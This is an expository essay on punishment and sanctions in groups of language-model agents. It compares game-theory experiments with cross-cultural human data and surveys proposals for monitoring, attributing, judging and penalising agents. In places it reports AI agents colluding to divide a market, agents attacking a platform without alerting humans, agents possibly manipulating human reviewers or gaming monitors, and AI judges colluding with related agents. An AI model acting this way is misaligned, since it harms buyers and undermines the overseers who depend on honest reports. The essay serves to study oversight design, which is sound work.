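In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvest from a shared stock that regrows, vote on a norm for how much to take, and can pay to punish others. The agents get no table of payoffs, so they have to infer the consequences of their actions from what happens and can't simply recall the answer from a textbook game. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from successful agents can together produce cooperation in several language models.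 This is more encouraging than the results from the standard game, but it doesn't separate the effect of punishment from that of copying successful agents.

### Which people the models are compared with

The experiments that compare models with people take their human results on punishment mainly from Germany and Switzerland. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 game whose players came from the University of Erfurt in Germany. Bin Tareaf names Fehr and Gächter's experiment in Zurich as the benchmark for punishment, though the paper's results section cites a later paper by Kepecs and others. Teo compares the models' choices without punishment with those of 96 students in St. Gallen. For the expected gain from punishment, about 12 tokens in the final round, Teo uses the 2002 Zurich experiment and the sixteen-city study.

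In the sixteen-city data, punishment raised average contributions by more than 5 tokens in St. Gallen, Zurich and Bonn, but did not raise them in Athens, Riyadh or Muscat. If researchers had instead taken their benchmark from Athens, they would have had no reason to say that AI agents who gain nothing from punishment behave unlike people.

Some of the models would still look unusual beside the sixteen cities. The largest fall in Bin Tareaf's experiment was 53 per cent of a 20-point endowment, or 10.6 points, far more than in any city. Four of Teo's six models lost about 2 tokens, also more than any city. The gap between the models and the cities is probably larger than it looks, because the models' figures come from the final round and the cities' are averages over ten rounds. Students' contributions without punishment had usually declined by the final round, so comparisons made then tend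 to favour punishment.

A match with one city would not mean much either. All six of Teo's models ended with contributions between 7.5 and 13.6 tokens, well inside the range of the sixteen cities, so each would roughly match some city. A better test would compare several features at once, including how contributions change over time, whom players punish and how they respond to being punished. The Qwen models that punished contributors resemble students in Muscat in whom they punished, but the models showed no sign of revenge.

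The same problem affects the game with a choice of communities, because results varied widely when researchers repeated it in seven European laboratories. GPT-4o's average contribution of 13.7 tokens was lower than the original players' but higher than the 10.7 that players in Valencia gave in the sanctioning community. Like the models, the human groups in Sutter and colleagues' experiment usually preferred rewards, voting for them over punishment.

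Bin Tareaf acknowledges that the human data come overwhelmingly from WEIRD samples, and that a model which misses these benchmarks may still resemble people in general. Comparing the models with people in all sixteen cities would take little extra work, because Herrmann and colleagues have already collected the human data.

### Wording, language and the size of the payoffs

Comparisons with people are also fragile because small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour as much as the option to punish does. Teo described the same fine, which cost 1 token to impose and removed 3, in four ways. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

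| Parameters (billions) | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The main results used the word "deduction". When the prompt said "fee" instead, the 7-billion model contributed slightly more than it did without fines, so even the finding that fines don't raise contributions depends a little on the label. The 14-billion model contributed 10.7 tokens when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points". That 4.8-token difference is more than twice the 2.2-token drop in its contributions when "deductions" became possible. Teo notes that harsher words had no consistent effect and concludes that the cost of the fine lowers cooperation, whatever the fine is called. That doesn't follow,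 because contributions varied with the label while the cost stayed the same.

Bin Tareaf's models were just as sensitive to the prompt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 percentage points. Most changes that left the information the same had no significant effect (63 of 71 comparisons), but a researcher who tries only one version of the prompt can't know whether it is one of the exceptions.

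Some apparent punishment may also be habit rather than a response to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder received 40 points, instead of nothing, for rejecting an offer, which makes it profitable to reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting at that threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People usually start accepting offers at a similar level in the ordinary game, so the model may have been reproducing human behavior instead of responding to the payoffs.

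*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affects cooperation. Each of five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. The game had no option for costly punishment. The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. They collected 10,000 games.

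Cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs in every model. Grok 4.20 cooperated on 27 per cent of moves at one payoff size and 91 per cent at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37 to 45 per cent. Within every model, this variation was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Cooperation was not highest in the same language for every model.

These differences are not evidence that the models reflect the cultures of the people who speak each language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts differed from the others in more than language. They listed the payoffs as penalties but then told the agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues draw no conclusion about culture. A model that plays in Chinese therefore can't stand in for the students in Beijing, where the option to punish didn't raise cooperation. Comparing the two would require prompts with the same meaning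 in every language and a game that allows punishment.

Instructions about character also had unexpected effects. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. Nobody has established why. Telling agents to cooperate, or to punish fairly, may therefore not work.

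### Results from older and smaller models

No published experiment seems to have let the leading models of 2026 punish each other in a public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Bin Tareaf and Teo used open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Niranjani and colleagues used only one model. The commercial models that Han and colleagues tested are newer, but several are the small, cheap versions in their families, and none had the option of paying to punish.

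The results also can't simply be extrapolated to future models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, models of some sizes punished contributors, while the largest punished low contributors. Larger Qwen3 models contributed less to the pool than smaller ones, but in Bin Tareaf's experiment the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models contributed more. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models do defect in the last round of a game with a known end, as theory predicts for selfish players. A model that looks ahead in this way might respond to a credible fine where the Qwen models didn't, or it might refuse to pay for punishment because others would get most of the benefit.

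## Sanctions in the oversight of groups of AI agents

When AI agents play the public goods game, the software records every contribution and carries out every fine. Agents that shop, trade or write code for different owners have no such system. Somebody has to notice what an agent did, find out whose agent it is, decide whether it broke a rule, penalise it and correct any mistakes. Each step takes money or time, or reduces someone's privacy.

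*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Social dilemmas like the public goods game are a form of conflict. For these, the report recommends research on "peer and pool incentivisation", which roughly corresponds to peer punishment and punishment from a common fund.

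### From an act to an appeal

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles a public goods game. Many agents search a shared database, and one of them fills it with unverified summaries and near-duplicates. This costs that agent little, but every other agent gets worse results and pays more for each search.

Someone has to notice a violation before anyone can punish it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents' actions recorded in a log that nobody can alter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes oversight layers, software that flags doubtful actions and lets a person or another program stop them. Whoever runs this software pays for the computing and for the people who read the flags. Cheaper monitors may miss more, and people may ignore flags that come too often.

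Chan and colleagues also suggest that agents report incidents involving other agents. The company running an agent often can't see what it did to other people's agents, and no company can monitor an agent that runs on its owner's computer. Reporting brings back the second-order free-rider problem, because the reporting agent's user bears the burden while the benefit goes mostly to others. Developers could avoid this by building agents that always report, but current agents may not report unprompted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, found a few agents that objected to what others were doing but none that alerted a human.

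The next step is to trace the act to someone who can be held responsible. Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, linked where necessary to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Tomašev and colleagues would require that link for any agent entering the market, including agents that other agents create. Owners and users would give up some privacy. A leaked register could show attackers whom to target, and less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

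*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the model searches its records for that text. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it. A version that relies on the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording also worked against evasion.

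Someone then has to judge the case. A simple program can count duplicate entries, but Tomašev and colleagues expect complicated tasks to need AI judges, which would compare an agent's work with its contract and return a pass or a fail. Independent organisations would have to supply these judges and protect them from manipulation, and the market's operator would probably pay for them. The operator would also have to deal with false reports, which Chan and colleagues expect to become more convincing as agents improve.

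Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a bond to penalize agents. An agent deposits assets before taking on a high-stakes task and loses them if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The forfeited assets go to an insurance pool or the injured party, so the penalty destroys no wealth, unlike a punishment point in the standard game. But honest owners must also tie up money, just as contributors to a sanctioning fund pay even when everyone cooperates.

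In the database example, the paper instead proposes charging an agent a higher fee to add an entry that closely duplicates existing ones. This makes the polluter pay without an accuser or a trial, but only if a formula can distinguish useless repetition from useful backup. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this distinction depends on the context.

Finally, the system needs a way to correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, for example by reversing a payment. The other party to the deal bears part of the cost, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if they can undo everything. Tomašev and colleagues want safe procedures for restarting an agent after an unjustified interruption. Both remedies work only if someone first finds the mistake, and appealing to the judge who made it is unlikely to help much.

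| Step | Who bears most of the cost | Built or tested | Proposed for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Whoever runs the monitor | Monitoring by AI companies; oversight layers in some agent software | Market-wide logs; reports filed by agents |
| Attributing | Owners and users, in privacy | Logins to online services; tracing by planted text | IDs that work across services; a register of owners |
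| Judging | The operator, and anyone wrongly accused | Fixed rules applied by a program in a simulated market | AI judges that rule on contracts |
| Penalising | The agent's owner | Warnings, fines and suspensions in the same simulated market | Forfeited bonds; shared reputation scores |
| Appealing and repairing | The operator, and parties to reversed deals | Disputes over card payments; software that restores a saved state | Standard ways to reverse agents' actions |

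Many of these tools work only if an agent can't easily leave. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes designed economies from those that arise on their own, and closed economies from those open to the wider economy. An operator can demand IDs and bonds in a market it designed and controls. But if agents can trade just as well elsewhere on the internet, the ones most likely to misbehave have the most reason to avoid that market.

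### A sanction system in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested judging and penalising together in *Institutional AI* (2026). Two AI agents ran competing firms and decided each round how much of two goods to produce. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. In an earlier experiment by Lin and others, agents in this kind of market had divided it between them, with each firm specialising in the good it could make more cheaply. Nobody had told them to collude, and they couldn't talk to each other.

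The researchers compared three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and a sanction system. In the sanction system, a program monitored public data on output, prices and market shares. When it detected a forbidden pattern, it opened a case, and the firm could receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Firms could return to good standing after a set time or by earning credits. A companion paper on the wider framework, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), calls the published map of these stages a governance graph and describes a record of each agent's sanctions that other monitoring systems can consult. The graph in the experiment includes no way to contest a finding.

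Each condition had 90 runs, using six pairings of smaller, faster models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50 per cent) without rules and 5 runs (5.6 per cent) with sanctions. The average collusion rating fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

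$$pS \ge \pi_C-\pi_N,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a penalty, $S$ is what the penalty costs the firm, and $\pi_C$ and $\pi_N$ are its profits from colluding and from competing. With the demand and costs of the earlier experiment, a firm earns about 1,444 per round under ordinary competition. It earns 1,800 if each firm makes only its cheaper good, in the most profitable amount. Colluding therefore gains it about 356, and a penalty that follows half the time has to cost at least 711.

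This condition assumes that the program never penalises firms that compete. If it penalises them with probability $p_0$, the deterrent falls to $(p-p_0)S$, just as antisocial punishment weakened the deterrent in the sixteen cities.

The result is strong evidence that sanctions can break up a pattern of behaviour that a written ban leaves in place, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit, because the scale measures how far the firms specialise and how concentrated the sales of each good are, not how high prices rise. In the earlier experiment, agents often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, which would count as severe collusion on the scale. But at those quantities, each good would cost 57.5, less than the 63.3 under ordinary competition, and the firms would earn slightly less than by competing.

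The fines may not explain all of the difference between the sanction system and the ban. Agents under the sanction system also received a notice every round about their status, the penalties and how to recover, while agents under the ban saw only a fixed text. A test with notices but no fines would show how much the fines added. The agents' behavior was also easy to observe and attribute in this experiment, because there were only two firms and all their output was public.

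### Peers or a central overseer

Among people, peer punishment did not reliably raise contributions in about a third of the sixteen cities. Central punishment worked among Ugandan farmers but not in a laboratory experiment with unreliable information. Without a comparison of the two under the same rules in several countries, it is unclear whether either is generally better.

A central program reduced market division among AI agents, while language-model agents showed no clear gain from fining each other in the standard public goods game. The comparison isn't fair because the games and models were different. The central program also followed fixed rules about which behaviour to penalise, whereas some Qwen models fined contributors, so the program's advantage may come from its rules rather than from having one overseer. Researchers could test this by letting agents fine each other only when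 a program had confirmed a violation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a mixture of this kind, modelled on how the Mbuti hunters treated Cephu. An agent that sees a breach reports it. Once somebody has verified the report, every agent that deals with the offender restricts those dealings in proportion to the breach, then restores them when the offender has made amends. This would spread the burden of punishing, but it remains a proposal.

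### Anonymous or named sanctioners

Naming punishers exposes them to retaliation, but keeping them anonymous doesn't prevent all harmful punishment, since students in some of the sixteen cities punished contributors even when anonymous. The experiments on retaliation were run in only a few places, so they can't show whether naming punishers does more harm in some populations than in others.

No published test seems to compare named and anonymous sanctioners among AI agents. Being punished hardly made the Qwen agents punish more, so revenge may matter less among agents like these. But a company whose agent loses a contract after a complaint may well want to retaliate against the company behind the complaint.

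An overseer could know who filed a report without telling the accused. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities behind agents and reveal them only when needed. Using this arrangement for reports would protect honest reporters from retaliation and still let the overseer trace false reports. It would also give the intermediary a lot of power, and a leak would expose everyone who had filed a report.

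### Proof before penalty

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 actions, 100 of which break a rule. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the violations but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless actions. It therefore flags 90 violations and 495 harmless actions. If the operator fined an agent for every flag, about 85 per cent of the fines would be for harmless actions.

A second check of the 585 flagged actions, equally accurate but independent of the first, would leave 81 violations and about 25 harmless actions flagged. About 77 per cent of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the two checks together would miss 19 violations, compared with 10 for the first check alone. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and makes the same errors, all 585 actions would remain flagged.

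The human evidence also supports basing sanctions on reliable information, since moderate errors made peer punishment escalate in the experiment by Fischer and others. That single experiment can't show whether people elsewhere are more cautious. The simulated market required evidence before a penalty but wasn't tested without that requirement, so it doesn't show how much requiring evidence helped.

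Waiting for proof can be dangerous when agents act quickly. Tomašev and colleagues would let an automatic system block a suspect agent and freeze its bond, then have someone investigate. The bond would be lost only after an overseer confirmed the offence. This division is sensible because an operator can lift a freeze, although an innocent owner still loses the work the agent would have done while it was blocked.

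### Penalties or reputation

Reputation promoted cooperation more than costly punishment did among the Teop, but that result comes from one small-scale society. No published study seems to have compared the two with AI agents.

The threat of a bad reputation deters an AI agent less than a person if the agent's owner can replace it with one under a new identity. Suppose an agent gains 12 tokens by cheating, and its owner can buy a new identity for 2. The threat then deters cheating only if newcomers earn at least 10 tokens less than established agents before others trust them. Honest newcomers also bear that loss.

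Tomašev and colleagues want each ID linked to a legal owner, partly because this makes it harder to start again under a new ID. But an owner can also keep the ID and replace the model behind it, so that a good record describes a system that no longer exists. A bond avoids some of these problems because the owner loses the money even if the agent gets a new ID. Reputation costs less to use and can draw on many small experiences, so a market could reasonably combine the two by requiring larger bonds from agents with short records.

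### Agreed or imposed rules

Voting on a rule raised cooperation in several Western experiments, but participants in China contributed most under an imposed rule. The benefit of a vote may therefore depend on what people expect of authority.

The evidence on AI agents doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. Niranjani and others compared rules from a search program with rules that agents had voted on, but the two sets differed in content. A better test would give every agent the same rules and tell only some of them, truthfully, that earlier agents like them had chosen these rules in a vote. The simulated market shows that imposed rules can change agents' behaviour, but it didn't compare them with rules chosen by vote.

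Votes may matter more to owners than to agents, since owners decide whether to join a market and whether to accept a fine. Letting owners vote could make them more willing to comply, at least in places where people expect a say.

The proposals also differ on how much agents should know about the rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the penalties and the settings that governed them. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring from agents to prevent them from gaming it. A threat can deter an agent only if the agent knows what is forbidden and what it stands to lose. The agent doesn't need to know the monitor's exact threshold for raising a flag, and knowing it would let the agent stop just short of it.

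### The case for applying human results

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people rebuking, forgiving and avoiding one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that agents may therefore respond to disapproval from other agents, but says nobody knows whether it changes their later conduct. It adds that the effect may differ between an agent that directs others, a helper created for a single task, and agents from different organisations. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that emotional wording affects how well models perform, but also that models don't reliably follow instructions. This evidence favours testing whether the human results hold for agents over assuming that they do.

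The more convincing argument for applying these findings to groups of AI agents is that people remain involved. Owners pay the fines, users file complaints, and employees review flagged actions and hear appeals. Findings about human revenge, legitimacy and suspicion apply to these people even if their agents have no such reactions. For example, people contributed less when they knew that punishers were paid to punish, so owners may distrust a market operator that keeps the fines it imposes. Differences between populations could also matter, because owners in the same market may have different expectations of authority in Boston, Beijing and Muscat.

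This argument applies only to the extent that people actually make the decisions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could take more actions than humans can check, or manipulate the people checking them. If reviewers approve whatever the software recommends, their attitudes to punishment will have little influence on the outcome.

### The case against

Groups of agents may consist of copies of one model, unlike any group of people in the experiments. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate AI systems easily. If 20 per cent of people punish contributors, fewer than 1 in 500 random groups of four consist entirely of such people. If 20 per cent of models punish contributors and each group contains copies of a single model, the average share of punishers is the same, but 20 per cent of groups consist entirely of such agents and the rest contain none. A minority of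 fair-minded punishers can discipline selfish players in a mixed human group, but a group of identical selfish agents has no such minority.

Agents also lack a stable interest in keeping what a fine takes away. A student who loses tokens in an experiment takes home less money. An agent may act as if it wants profit because its prompt tells it to, and stop when the prompt changes. An agent created for a single task has no later earnings to protect. The fine can still reach the owner, who may then correct the agent, but this is slower than deterring the agent directly. Suspending an agent's access is the safer penalty when its response to a fine is unknown.

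*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues that nobody can rely on agents to adopt a society's values, so governing them has to depend entirely on formal penalties. Human institutions can also draw on moral commitment and concern for reputation. In China, for example, even a fine too small to deter a selfish player raised contributions. If agents respond only to payoffs, a fine that small would have no effect. Penalties copied from human institutions may therefore be too low.

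In a public goods game, more cooperation is usually better because everyone affected is a member of the group. In a market, however, sellers can cooperate by colluding against buyers. Two agents that had agreed to keep prices high could punish a third for lowering its price, and the more effective the punishment, the more buyers would pay. In such cases, the finding that punishment sustains cooperation among humans is a reason to worry about giving agents the power to punish.

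An overseer from outside the group avoids this problem only if it stays independent. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a risk for safety methods that set AI systems against each other. An AI judge could overlook violations by agents built on the same model because it shares their blind spots or cooperates with them. Using a judge from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but models from different companies can also collude, as some pairs did in the simulated market.
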